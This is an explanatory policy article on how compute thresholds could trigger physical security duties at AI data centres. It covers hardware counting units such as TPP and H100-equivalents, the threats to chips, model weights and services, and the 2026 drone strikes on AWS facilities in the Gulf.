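# Physical security thresholds for AI computing facilities and how to count mixed and dispersed hardware

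## What a compute threshold is and which rules have used one

A compute threshold is an amount of computing capacity, or of computing work, at which a legal duty begins. A physical security threshold is a compute threshold based on the capacity a facility holds. Above it, the operator must protect the facility to a set standard, which may include barriers, guards and access controls. Security rules for radioactive sources have used similar thresholds for years. The idea is much newer for AI hardware, and the thresholds that governments and researchers have written so far mostly lead to paperwork or inspection.

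### Hardware, rates and amounts

An accelerator, or AI chip, is a chip built for the arithmetic of AI training and use. Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the best-known kind, and Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) are another. A server is a box that holds several accelerators, often eight, together with ordinary processors and network ports. Legal texts sometimes call it a host, a chassis or a machine. Cables and switches join servers into a cluster, which is a set of accelerators that can work on one job. A data centre is the building that houses this equipment, with its power supply and cooling. One data centre can hold several clusters, and one cluster can stretch over several buildings, so an operator who secures one building may not be securing the whole cluster.

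Engineers give the speed of an accelerator in operations per second, an operation being a single piece of arithmetic such as an addition or a multiplication. NVIDIA's H100, which has become the customary yardstick, reaches 989 trillion operations per second at its peak when it works with 16-bit numbers. That figure is a rate. Training a model uses up an amount, the total number of operations from the start of the run to its end. The two are easy to confuse, since writers abbreviate the amount as FLOP (floating-point operations) and the rate as FLOP/s or FLOPS. The relation between them is simple:

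total operations = peak rate × share of the peak achieved × time in seconds

A cluster with a peak speed of 10^20 operations per second would take about eleven and a half days to complete 10^26 operations if it ran continuously at that peak, and 23 days at half the peak. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) calculated that 16 H100s, running at half their peak speed with 8-bit numbers, would take 7.3 days to complete 10^22 operations and two years to complete 10^24.

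Rules about models usually count the amount of computation because it helps indicate how capable the finished model may be. A rule about guarding needs the rate of computation, or a stand-in such as memory or electrical power, because it covers machines that are in a particular place before any training run begins, when the run may exist only as a plan. Limiting the rate also restrains the amount. Scher and colleagues rely on this link in the draft treaty they wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and caps the computing capacity that anyone may keep without monitoring, so that an illegal run on unmonitored chips would be impractically slow.

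A sufficiently high compute threshold exempts nearly everyone, including ordinary offices with computers. When the US Commerce Department proposed reporting thresholds in 2024, it estimated that between zero and 15 companies exceeded them. A number also leaves less room for dispute than a phrase such as "powerful AI facility". The more basic reason for using compute is that regulators have nothing better to measure in advance. Scher and colleagues write that they would prefer to limit training by what the trained system can do, but that nobody can confidently predict this before training, so they treat computing resources as an available proxy. A known weakness of this proxy is that, as training methods improve, the same number of operations produces a more capable model, so a fixed threshold gradually comes to correspond to a higher level of capability.

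### Reporting, monitoring and protection

Crossing a threshold can trigger three duties: reporting, monitoring and physical protection. Under a reporting duty, the operator tells a public authority what hardware it owns and where it is. Under a monitoring duty, inspectors or instruments check what the chips are doing. A physical protection duty requires the operator to keep intruders out, or at least to detect and delay them, whether or not the authority ever checks the computing itself.

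A definition written for one duty may work badly for another. An operator that wrongly concludes a reporting rule covers it files an unnecessary form, but the same mistake under a protection rule means building a perimeter and hiring guards. A reporting rule can also treat machines in three cities as one quantity, since one form can list three addresses, whereas a guard force protects a single site. Monitoring and protection can even conflict. The treaty that Scher and colleagues propose gives inspectors continuing physical access to the chips, and they see an advantage in concentrating chips in few places because other states could disable them more easily there. A security officer would treat both the inspectors' access and the ease of disabling the chips as problems to manage.

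### The American definition and the covered chip cluster

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the safe development of AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 required the Secretary of Commerce to make anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "potential large-scale computing cluster" report its existence, location and total computing power (Federal Register, 2023). The order included a definition to apply until Commerce wrote its own. Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) published a proposed definition on 11 September 2024 (Federal Register, 2024). The draft treaty of 2025 applies its controls to a different unit, the "covered chip cluster". The table compares the three texts. A gigabit per second (Gbit/s) is a billion bits per second.

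| Element | Executive Order 14110 (2023) | Commerce proposal (2024) | Draft treaty (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | Machines co-located in a single data centre | No condition | Co-location is one of three ways to qualify |
| Link speed | Over 100 Gbit/s | Over 300 Gbit/s | Over 25 Gbit/s in total between servers is another way to qualify |
| Joint work | No condition | No condition | Being networked to perform workloads together is another way to qualify |
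| Capacity | 10^20 operations per second | More than 10^20 operations per second, without sparsity | More than 16 H100-equivalents |
| Memory | No condition | No condition | Alternative to capacity: more than the memory of 16 H100s, 1,280 GB |
| Duty | Reporting | Quarterly reporting | Declaration, monitoring and inspection |

Both American texts cover machines "transitively connected" by data centre networking. If server A has a fast link to server B, and B has one to C, then A and C belong to the same set even if no cable joins them directly. Both texts count the chips' theoretical maximum performance, so an operator cannot lower its total by running the cluster inefficiently. The phrase "without sparsity" in the proposal excludes the higher speeds that makers can advertise for a mode in which a chip skips some of the zeros in its calculations. BIS also specified that multiplying two numbers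 and adding a third counts as two operations. Otherwise, two honest operators could have reported totals that differed by a factor of two.

Neither the order nor the proposal specifies the precision of the numbers used in the calculation. Data Center Dynamics' *Biden AI executive order says companies will have to report large compute* pointed out this gap in the order. Precision affects how many chips it takes to reach the threshold of 10^20 operations per second. At 16 bits, it takes about 101,000 H100s running at peak speed. At 8 bits, it takes about 51,000, because each H100 works twice as fast.

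BIS made two changes to the order's test of which machines count together. It raised the link speed from 100 to 300 Gbit/s, which narrowed the definition, since a hall with 200 Gbit/s links would have met the order's speed condition but would fail the proposal's. It also dropped co-location, which widened the definition, at least potentially, to machines in different buildings or cities. How far is uncertain, because the proposal still required "data center networking", which could arguably exclude a long-distance line between two sites. Section 4.2 of the order also does not settle whether a campus of several buildings is a single data centre. BIS invited comments on both changes, but its explanation of the proposal gave no reason for either.

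The order also combined a rate with an amount in a separate rule on foreign customers of US cloud companies. It presumed that a model could help malicious cyber activity if its training needed more than 10^26 operations and took place on a cluster that met the same definition. The presumption would not have covered a slow run on many small clusters, however many operations it used.

These American texts treat physical security as a subject for companies to report on. Section 4.2 of the order required companies developing potentially dangerous general-purpose models to describe the physical and cybersecurity measures protecting their training runs and model weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained model; anyone who copies them has the model). BIS proposed asking about the same subjects when a company notified it of a large training run or cluster, and the company would have had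 30 days to answer. Neither the order nor the proposal set a minimum standard for physical security, so a company with weak protection could have complied by describing it.

Neither text is in force today. The White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) confirms that President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 on 20 January 2025, and a search found no final version of the 2024 proposal. Before the revocation, BIS had used the order once, for a mandatory survey that it sent in January 2024 to companies it had identified as developing such models.

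The covered chip cluster, a category in a draft treaty, has never had legal force, and its proponents concede that the political will for the treaty does not yet exist. The draft is still the more useful text for counting hardware because it defines a unit and gives worked examples. An H100-equivalent is the capacity of one H100, which is 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second or, in the measure that US export rules use, a Total Processing Performance (TPP) of 15,824. Any set of AI chips with a total capacity above 16 H100-equivalents is covered. The draft refers to "effective" capacity, but its worked figures add up the chips' peak ratings, not the capacity a cluster delivers in practice. The draft also uses the number 15,824 for two different quantities, the TPP of one H100 and the speed of 16 H100s in trillions of operations per second. The figures match because the bit length and the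 chip count are both 16.

The American definition applies only when every condition is met, while the draft treaty requires only one of its alternative tests to be met. A hall of 200,000 H100s joined by 50 Gbit/s links would have fallen outside the executive order, but its chips would qualify under the draft because they are in the same place, even with no cables between them. The draft's link test is also stricter than its lower figure of 25 Gbit/s suggests, because it adds up the bandwidth between servers, so many slower connections can together exceed that figure. The American texts do not explain whether their bandwidth figure applies to a cable, a port or a whole machine.

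Memory is a separate trigger. Seven accelerators with 192 GB each, the memory of AMD's MI300X, hold 1,344 GB in total and exceed the threshold regardless of their arithmetic speed. This condition is meant to hinder people who might spread one training run over many small sets of chips. Two servers with eight H100s each have exactly 16 chips and are not covered, while three in the same building are, an example the draft gives. Measured in 16-bit operations, the American threshold is about 6,300 times higher.

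The draft also bars states from breaking up a covered cluster to bring it under the limit, and owners from rotating small stocks of chips among sites to defeat monitoring. Broken chips count as working until inspectors certify their destruction. The proposed American regulation had no comparable rules. Under the draft, states must place covered clusters in declared facilities, update a register of chips and their connections at least every 90 days, give 14 days' notice before moving chips and admit inspectors. Here too, the article that imposes these duties sets no standard for walls, locks or guards.

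### Laws in force by late 2026

Searches up to December 2026 found no law in force that bases a duty of physical protection on a facility's total compute. The searches were short, turned up mainly American material and did not cover EU, UK or Chinese law, so such a rule may exist elsewhere.

The closest rule found is a US export regulation that BIS released on 16 November 2026 and that took effect three days later. According to a summary by the law firm Katten, *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), a supplier needs a licence to ship advanced AI chips if it knows that the data centre receiving them will provide more than 12,000,000 aggregate TPP, the capacity of about 758 H100s, to a company headquartered in China or another restricted country. This binding rule adds up capacity across linked data centres, including sites that share resources, balance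 workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. But it counts only the capacity that serves a class of customers, so an operator can move above or below the threshold by signing a contract, without moving a chip. National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) notes that chips already installed abroad can need a new authorisation when their use changes. This would be awkward for a physical security rule, because an operator could cross the threshold faster than it could build a perimeter.

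Physical security has also been a condition of a government benefit. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued an order on building AI data centres on federal land. Winston & Strawn's *Biden's Executive Order on Advancing United States Leadership in AI Infrastructure* (2025) lists physical security standards among the conditions for applicants selected for a site.

Other American measures set their thresholds in megawatts. The White House's *Accelerating Federal Permitting of Data Center Infrastructure* defines a data centre project as one that adds more than 100 megawatts of new load for AI work. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Nanette Barragán Moves AI Data Center Reporting From Voluntary to Mandatory* (2026) describes a bill pending in Congress that would require yearly environmental reports from any AI facility "or connected group" above 50 megawatts. TechRadar's *US AI data centers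 over 20MW could now cover more grid costs* reports that the Senate has passed another bill, with a 20-megawatt threshold, to make large data centres pay for the grid. These thresholds suit rules on permits, pollution and electricity bills, and they show that legislators are willing to regulate data centres by size.

### What a guarding rule has to settle

An invented case makes the open points concrete. An operator has 4,000 NVIDIA H100s (80 GB of memory each) in Hall 1 and 6,000 older NVIDIA A100s (80 GB) in Hall 2 of Site A. At Site B, 60 km away, it has 3,000 AMD MI300Xs (192 GB). It faces an equally invented rule that requires guarding above 5,000 H100-equivalents. The H100s alone come to 4 percent of the capacity in the American order and to 250 times that in the draft treaty. Under the invented rule they fall 1,000 short, so whether this operator needs guards depends on what else counts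 and for how much. Whoever drafts the rule has to decide:

- What is the guarding for? A thief who wants model weights, a thief who wants chips and an intruder who wants to use the machines are after different things, and they may call for different totals.
- Which unit measures capacity, and at what number length?
- How many H100s is an A100 or an MI300X worth, and may one simply add the results when the types differ so much in speed and memory?
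- Should the total reflect what the chips can do on paper or what a mixed cluster can deliver on one job?
- Do Halls 1 and 2 count together because they share a front door, because a fast cable joins them, or only if both are true?
- Does Site B join the sum at a distance of 60 km, and if it does, which site gets the guards?
- Why 5,000, and who changes the figure as chips and training methods improve?
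- What exactly must the operator build and staff once it is over the line, and does a facility ten times larger owe more?

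## Deciding what the protection is for

A physical security rule can protect four things at an AI facility: the chips, the model weights and the know-how behind them, the use of the running machines, and the service they provide to people outside. The harm that a burglar, a foreign intelligence service, a dishonest administrator or a hostile air force can do grows with a different quantity in each case. A compute threshold is based on the assumption that a facility with twice the capacity has about twice as much to lose. That is roughly true of chips and their use, but mostly false of weights. Whether it holds for sabotage depends on facts that a chip count doesn't include.

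### Chips and the use of them

Accelerators attract thieves because they are expensive and because export controls leave some buyers with no legal way to get them. The attacker may be an ordinary burglar, an employee who records working chips as broken and sells them, or the operator itself, secretly shipping hardware to a customer who can't legally buy it. Guards who work for the operator offer little protection against it, which is one reason the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues relies on registers, advance notice of shipments and outside inspectors.

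Summed compute is a fair measure of this loss. Twice as many H100s cost about twice as much to replace, and they give whoever receives them twice the capacity. The measure is less accurate across chip generations, because buyers also pay for memory, energy efficiency and compatible software. It is also less accurate for a single burglary at a very large site, because thieves can take only what they can carry. NVIDIA's DGX H100, a server with eight H100s, weighs about 130 kg. A lorry with a payload of five tonnes could carry 38 of them, or 304 H100s, whether the hall held 100,000 chips or the 4,000 in Hall 1 of the invented case. Thieves with time to pull the accelerators out of the servers could take more. Even one lorry load of servers is 19 times the draft treaty's limit, so a government that wants to keep chips out of a particular country has reason to guard sites far smaller than the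 invented threshold of 5,000.

Someone who needs computing power but cannot buy it may prefer to run a job on the chips where they are rather than steal them. That could be an outsider with stolen passwords, an administrator, or a customer who breaks the terms of a contract. The owner loses machine time, but the larger harm is usually what the intruder makes with the machines, such as a model that the law forbids. The number of operations the intruder can complete before anyone notices limits that harm. At half their peak speed with 16-bit numbers, the 4,000 H100s in Hall 1 would complete about 1.2 × 10^24 operations in a week, more than the draft treaty allows for a training run. One server with eight H100s would need 500 weeks to do the same work.

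Summed compute fits unauthorised use better than it fits any of the other three losses, but it is hard to choose which machines to count. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), which compares common security standards with the needs of data centres that train the most advanced models, warns that an attacker who takes over the management plane can spread across the whole cluster. The management plane is the networks and software that administrators use to start, update and repair servers, including a small controller inside each machine. The relevant total is therefore the capacity under one set of administrative controls. That may be one hall, several buildings or half of a shared hall, and its boundary may not match the site fence. Much unauthorised use also arrives over a network, so guards help mainly by keeping strangers away from the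 management plane's consoles and cables.

### Model weights and training secrets

Whoever copies a model's weights gets the result of a training run without paying for it. The owner keeps its copy but loses exclusivity and any control over how people use the model. It cannot get either back, whereas police may recover a stolen server. The Foundation for American Innovation expects the attackers to be capable states and sophisticated insiders, and expects the threat to grow as models become more capable. It also counts proprietary algorithms and training data as valuable assets.

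The size of the thing to be stolen is easy to work out:

parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8 = bytes

A model's parameters are the numbers learned in training. A model with one trillion parameters, stored at 8 bits each, takes up one terabyte. A DGX H100 server has eight internal data drives of 3.84 terabytes each, about 30.7 terabytes in all, so it can store 30 copies of the model, or 15 copies at 16 bits per parameter.

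Developers also save checkpoints, snapshots that let a long training run resume after a failure. The Foundation for American Innovation points out that each checkpoint is a portable copy of the model. It can be much larger than the finished weights because it includes the working state of the training algorithm. With a common training algorithm, a checkpoint takes up roughly 14 bytes per parameter, or 14 terabytes for this model, less than half of what the server's drives hold.

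Storing a model does not require accelerators. A file server without them counts as zero H100-equivalents but can hold the same terabyte, as can a portable drive. Good portable drives reach speeds of a gigabyte per second, at which copying the terabyte takes about 17 minutes.

Running the model takes more hardware, since the weights should fit in the accelerators' own memory. A server with eight H100s has 640 GB, which is too little. Two of these servers have 1,280 GB, which leaves some room for working data. Their 16 chips are 0.3 percent of the invented threshold, and even the much stricter draft treaty does not cover them.

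A cupboard with two servers can hold the same secret model weights as a site with 100,000 H100s, and a thief who succeeds at either gets all of them, even though the site has 6,250 times the computing capacity. A compute threshold can therefore miss the cupboard. It can also cover a large hall that has no secret weights to steal, because the hall forecasts the weather or runs only models whose developers have already published the weights.

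Developers train their most capable models on their largest clusters, so a compute threshold would probably catch most of the sites where the most valuable weights are created. Those sites also produce new checkpoints every day, and the engineers who know how the training works are there. But the threshold would miss the places where the weights go afterwards, such as a small site that answers customers' questions, a backup store or a test laboratory. A thief will choose the least protected site, so a rule that covers only the training site may move the theft elsewhere.

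A better trigger for protecting weights is whether the site holds a complete copy of a model whose training took more than a stated number of operations. This test measures the compute used to train the model, wherever that happened, rather than the speed of the machines on site. Totals are of little use here because a second copy in the same building hardly increases the loss, though copies at several sites give a thief more places to try. RAND's security levels for weights, of which SL5 is the highest, are likewise based on the attacker a developer needs to resist rather than on a hardware total. Totals are even less suitable for training secrets, since a decisive trick may fit on a page of notes or exist only in an engineer's head.

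### Sabotage and the strikes of March 2026

A saboteur wants the facility to stop working or to work wrongly. The saboteur may be an armed force, a militant group, an insider or an angry neighbour. Some of the damage grows with the number of chips. If a cluster saves a checkpoint every hour, a sudden stop wastes up to an hour of work by every accelerator in it. Harm to the public depends more on who relies on the site than on how many chips it has. A few hundred chips that read scans for hospitals may matter more on a given day than 10,000 chips running an experiment. A subtler saboteur may tamper with a training run to spoil the model, which does harm later, wherever people use the model.

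An attacker can stop the chips without getting near them. Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026) identifies the cooling, fire suppression and access control systems as weak spots. Anthony Ferrante, who heads cybersecurity at the consultancy FTI, said that someone who compromised such systems could in effect shut down every computer in the building. If Halls 1 and 2 in the invented case share a substation or a cooling plant, its failure would stop both, even if no data cable joins them and each has its own locked door.

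In the clearest case so far, Iranian drones hit data centres of Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud computing division, in March 2026. The strikes came during the war that began when the United States and Israel attacked Iran. According to The Nation's *AWS Bahrain data centre disrupted amid war-linked drone activity*, Reuters described the strike in the United Arab Emirates as the first known military disruption of a data centre run by a large American technology company.

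Amazon divides each of its cloud regions into at least three availability zones, each made up of one or more data centres. The zones are far enough apart that a fire or power cut in one should not affect the others. On 1 March, at about 4:30 pm local time, objects struck a data centre in one of the three Emirati zones and started a fire. The fire brigade cut the power, including the generators, according to the public AWS status log. Amazon's main storage service carried on normally because its engineers had designed it to survive the loss of one zone. About 17 hours later, a second zone began having problems and then lost power. The storage service began to fail, and customers could no longer start new machines anywhere in the region, although machines already running in the third zone mostly kept working.

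Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the breakdown to the simultaneous loss of two zones. According to the log, the zones failed most of a day apart, but the second failed long before anyone could repair the first, so the point about backup still holds. Amazon later confirmed that drones had directly struck two of its Emirati facilities and that a third drone had damaged a facility in Bahrain by coming down nearby. Water used to fight the fires caused further damage.

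AWS's estimates of recovery time kept growing. On the first day it expected to need several hours, by 2 March at least a day, and by 30 April several months. Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months* (2026) reported that 37 services were still listed as disrupted at that point. On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not restore data held only in the first zone to be hit, while work continued in the other two. In mid-November, more than eight months after the first strike, the log still showed the Emirati event as open. Its list of disrupted services included Bedrock and SageMaker, which customers use to run and train AI models.

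Bahrain fared worse than this, because a second zone failed in April and the whole region went offline, as The Times of Israel's *Amazon’s AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers* reported from Reuters. Markovic (2026), in *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain*, quotes Amazon's admission that it could not recover anything stored only in that region. Amazon promised its next update for early 2027. Most customers had left the region before the losses became permanent.

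How much the public suffered is less certain. Christian lists three large Emirati banks, two payment companies and Careem, a ride-hailing and delivery app, among those with outages. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* (2026) also reported the bank outages but added that nobody had established whether the damage at Amazon caused them. Reuters later cited a person familiar with the matter who said the damage had affected some banking operations. Christian also describes customers, such as public agencies and hospitals, that could not switch to a working region abroad because the law required them to keep their data inside the country. The damage therefore harmed them more than it harmed businesses that could move.

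None of this tracks chip count. These are general cloud sites, and the failures that spread furthest were in storage and database services, which do not depend on accelerators. A threshold in H100-equivalents could have excluded these buildings. The harm also grew out of proportion to the capacity lost. Losing one zone of three was a nuisance for customers who had spread their work across the region, but losing a second broke the region. A sum of capacity gives zones of similar size similar weight, so it cannot show that the harm jumps when the backup is lost.

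The strikes also show the limits of a rule written against theft. Chan (2026) notes in *Iran's revenge* that the guards, fences, cameras and alarms at such sites are there to keep intruders out and offer no defence against missiles. Brian Levine, a former US cybercrime prosecutor, told Bloomberg Government that a data centre can do very little about a bomb from a fighter jet. Air defence is a job for the state, and no operator could comply with a rule that required it. A rule can instead require copies of important data in another region, power and cooling that do not fail together, and an agreement with the fire brigade about who may cut the generators.

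Some of these measures conflict with protection from theft. The Times of Israel reports that the Emirates are revising the plan for a large AI data centre project and considering dispersed sites, as well as underground and blast-resistant ones. Dispersal reduces the damage from one strike, but it also gives the operator more perimeters to guard. If each site counts separately, dispersal may also put every site below the threshold.

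### One threshold or separate triggers

The best argument for a single compute threshold is practical. An operator can work out its total from a purchase list. An authority can check that total roughly from outside, since a large data centre and its power supply are hard to hide, though power use indicates the scale of a facility better than its exact mix of chips. Chip halls also stay in place, whereas weights can be sent across a continent in minutes, so a duty that depended on where the weights were would be hard to enforce. An official list of every place that holds valuable weights would itself be worth stealing. The same fence and guards also protect everything on the site, whatever an intruder is after.

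However, a single threshold based on summed compute would apply the duty to the wrong facilities for two of the four aims, and those may be the two for which the public most needs a rule. Bloomberg Government reports that data centre owners now largely decide for themselves what physical security they want. Owners have a strong reason to protect chips they paid for, but weaker reasons to spend money preventing the harm others suffer when someone misuses a stolen model or a bank's systems go down.

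Separate triggers also have drawbacks. A trigger based on weights depends on what the operator admits to storing, and leaves room for dispute over whether partial, encrypted or compressed copies count. A trigger based on dependence requires a map of who relies on which site. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had set out to study how data centre failures could spread to sectors such as healthcare, but a partial government shutdown stopped the work, according to Bloomberg Government. Such links are hard to trace even after the event, as the doubt about the Emirati banks shows.

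On balance, a drafter does better with a compute threshold for chips and their use, plus a yes-or-no trigger for weights that applies to sites of any size. Dependence is probably best left for the authority to designate case by case, because no formula yet captures it. The draft treaty's separate limit on memory is a modest precedent for having more than one trigger. This approach makes the rule longer and requires some inspections inside small server rooms, but a compute threshold alone would impose no security requirements on the two-server cupboard with a frontier model in it.

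| Asset | Likely attackers | Fitting measure | Does adding up make sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips | Thieves, smugglers, insiders, the operator itself | Total capacity or replacement value | Yes, though one burglary takes only what thieves can carry |
| Model weights and training secrets | States, insiders | Whether the site holds a full copy, and how capable the model is | No, because one copy is enough |
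| Use of the machines | Intruders, administrators, customers in breach of contract | Capacity under one set of administrative controls, and time before detection | Yes, across all machines that one intruder could command |
| Service to outside users | Armed forces, militants, insiders | Who depends on the site, and what spare capacity exists elsewhere | Only for parts that fail together, and the harm can jump when a backup fails |

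## Choosing the unit of computing capacity

A threshold for chips and their use needs a unit that lets an operator and an inspector calculate the same total without running the machines. The unit should also work for chips designed after legislators write the rule. The table compares seven candidates. US export rules use Total Processing Performance (TPP), and one H100-equivalent is a TPP of 15,824.

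| Unit | Who can check it | What it leaves out | How it ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | Anyone who can count servers or read an invoice | Differences between chips, which can exceed tenfold | Fastest, because each generation does more per chip |
| Raw operations per second | Anyone with the data sheets, once the rule fixes a number length | Memory | Badly, because shorter number formats inflate the totals |
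| TPP | Anyone with the data sheets; US export officials already collect it | Memory, and whether anyone uses a chip's fastest format | Slowly until 2025, when 4-bit arithmetic began to distort it |
| H100-equivalents | As for TPP | As for TPP | As for TPP, and the H100 itself will leave the market |
| Accelerator memory | Anyone with the data sheets | Speed | Memory per chip grows with most generations |
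| Electrical power | Utilities, grid operators, outside observers | What the electricity is for | Newer chips do more per megawatt |
| Purchase value | Auditors, customs officers, insurers | Discounts and second-hand prices | Newer chips do more per dollar, and shortages move prices |

### Number formats and the meaning of 10^20

A chip stores each number in a fixed quantity of bits. Sixteen bits can represent 65,536 different values, eight bits 256 and four bits only 16. Shorter numbers need less circuitry and less memory traffic, so a chip usually doubles its speed each time the length halves. They also lead to more calculation errors, as *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), explains. Data sheets label the formats FP16, FP8 and FP4 for floating-point numbers, which can include fractions, and INT8 or INT4 for whole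 numbers.

A limit in raw operations per second therefore has no fixed meaning until the rule states a length. The American order stated none, so its limit of 10^20 could mean twice as many H100s at 16 bits as at 8. The gap is wider for NVIDIA's next generation, Blackwell, which added floating-point arithmetic at 4 bits. IFP's figures for a server with eight B300s, the top Blackwell chip, imply that each chip performs 4,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 13,500 trillion at 4 bits. Reaching 10^20 would take about 7,400 B300s at 4 bits, 22,200 at 8 bits, and 44,400 at 16 bits, where the chip runs at half its 8-bit speed. An operator with 10,000 B300s could truthfully report 135 percent of the limit at 4 bits, 45 percent at 8 bits, or 22.5 percent at 16 bits.

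Old chips have the same problem. NVIDIA's A100 data sheet lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 1,248 trillion with 4-bit integers, so the limit could mean 320,500 A100s or 80,100.

Naming one bit length in the rule would remove the ambiguity. Past practice favours 16 bits, since IFP reports that most models in 2025 still used 16-bit formats for training. But a 16-bit rule would favour chips that are fast at 8 or 4 bits and slow at 16, and makers could design chips that way.

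### Sparse and dense speeds

Chip makers advertise higher speeds with sparsity, but only specially prepared models can reach them. Recent NVIDIA chips can skip zero weights if two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. NVIDIA states in its description of the H100's design that this doubles the speed reached without skipping, which is called the dense speed.

Data sheets differ in which speed they show. For the 80 GB A100, NVIDIA lists both 16-bit speeds, 312 trillion and 624 trillion. NVIDIA's H100 product page lists only the higher one, 1,979 trillion, with an asterisk. The dense speed is half of that, or 989 trillion. Someone who copied the first number from each source would count an A100 as 0.16 of an H100, half the correct figure.

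Specialists can make mistakes here too. IFP's cost comparison lists a server of eight A100s at 5 quadrillion 16-bit operations per second. This is the headline figure in the server's data sheet from NVIDIA (2020), and it matches eight times the A100's sparse speed. The same comparison lists the H200 server at 16 quadrillion, which is eight times the H200's dense speed at 8 bits.

US export rules count only dense speeds. Counting sparse speeds instead would not change the ratios among NVIDIA chips that support sparsity, because every figure would double. But other chips lack this feature. A rule that counted sparse speeds would make a hall of NVIDIA chips appear twice as large as a hall of these other chips with the same dense speed.

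### How TPP works

The formula stands in the technical notes to the US export rules, which the Federal Register (2024) printed on 4 April 2024:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate of multiply-accumulate computations, in trillions per second. A multiply-accumulate multiplies two numbers and adds a third (D = A × B + C), and AI models consist largely of such steps. The industry counts each one as two operations, as the Commerce proposal did, so 2 × MacTOPS is normally the speed on the data sheet. The bit length is that of the longer of the two numbers multiplied, even if the chip keeps the running total in a longer format. If a chip has several processing units, its TPP is the sum of theirs.

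For the H100 at 16 bits, the calculation goes as follows:

1. Half the advertised 1,979 trillion operations per second gives a dense speed of 989 trillion.
2. Half of that is 494.5 trillion multiply-accumulates per second, so MacTOPS is 494.5.
3. 2 × 494.5 × 16 = 15,824.

At 8 bits the dense speed is 1,979 trillion operations per second, and 1,979 × 8 = 15,832. The two results differ by 0.05 percent, only because NVIDIA rounded its figures. Multiplying by the bit length cancels the gain in speed from shorter numbers, so TPP is the same for any format as long as halving the length exactly doubles the speed. If formats give different results, the rule uses the highest. The H100's 64-bit mode, at 67 trillion operations per second, gives only 4,288, so it doesn't affect the chip's TPP.

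A chip's TPP depends on its maker's claims, because the rule uses the highest speed in the maker's literature. An early H100 data sheet from NVIDIA (2024) rounds the sparse 16-bit speed up to 2,000 trillion operations per second, which would make the TPP 16,000. That is 1 percent higher than the TPP from the unrounded speed, enough to put an operator with 4,950 H100s above the invented threshold of 5,000 H100-equivalents. A rule can avoid disputes over such differences by listing the TPP of each common chip.

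Several procedures already produce the figures for such a list. Exporters who use a simplified notification must supply the chip's TPP and a data sheet, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Notification Advance Computing (NAC) process available*. Under the regulations reproduced by CustomsMobile, exporters applying for a licence must add up the TPP of every chip in an item.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) introduced outside testing. To get a case-by-case decision instead of a probable refusal, an exporter shipping chips such as the H200 to China must have a laboratory confirm the chips' TPP. The laboratory must be headquartered in the United States and have no financial stake in the deal, and it may test a sample from each batch. The exporter must also describe the physical security at the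 receiving site. A physical security rule based on TPP could reuse these test results, at least for chips tested this way.

Export officials have had to replace their unit before. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) switched from millions of theoretical operations per second to weighted trillions of operations per second. The newer measure counted only arithmetic on numbers of 64 bits or more, which suited the scientific supercomputers of the time. An H100 does 67 trillion such operations per second, about 3 percent of its dense speed at 8 bits, so that measure would leave out most of what AI developers buy the chip for.

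### Converting chips to H100-equivalents

Dividing a chip's TPP by 15,824 gives its value in H100-equivalents. Some analysts instead divide the chip's dense 8-bit speed by the H100's, which is 1,979 trillion operations per second. The table shows both results for the three chips in the invented case and for four others. The A100's 8-bit and 4-bit modes handle only whole numbers, but the export rule counts whole-number operations the same way as floating-point operations.

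| Chip | Dense speed at 8 bits (trillions per second) | Dense speed at 4 bits (trillions per second) | TPP | H100-equivalents by TPP | H100-equivalents by 8-bit speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 296 | None | 2,368 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| NVIDIA A100 | 624 | 1,248 | 4,992 | 0.315 | 0.315 |
| NVIDIA H100 and H200 | 1,979 | None | 15,824 | 1 | 1 |
| AMD MI300X | 2,615 | None | 20,912 | 1.32 | 1.32 |
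| NVIDIA B200 | 4,500 | 9,000 | 36,000 | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| NVIDIA B300 | 4,500 | 13,500 | 54,000 | 3.4 | 2.3 |

The choice of method hardly matters for any chip but the last. *Unpacking the H200 Export Policy* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), another Washington think tank, uses both methods. It counts in H200-equivalents, which are the same as H100-equivalents for speed. For AMD's MI325X, it uses sales data from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware. According to those data, the chips sold were equivalent to 97,000 H200s, a figure CNAS describes as based on dense 8-bit speeds.

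CNAS uses TPP to convert Huawei's chips to H200-equivalents. It averages two forecasts of Chinese production in 2026 and arrives at 390,000 H200-equivalents. One forecast was 300,000 of Huawei's 910C chips, and the other was 600,000 910Cs plus 100,000 of the newer 910D, which CNAS assumes to be about as fast as an H100. IFP separately estimates that an H200 has about 32 percent more processing power than a 910C, which makes a 910C worth 0.76 of an H200. At that ratio, the two forecasts come to 227,000 and 555,000 H200-equivalents, which average 391,000. The conversion therefore adds almost no uncertainty to CNAS's figure, while the production forecasts differ by more than a factor of two.

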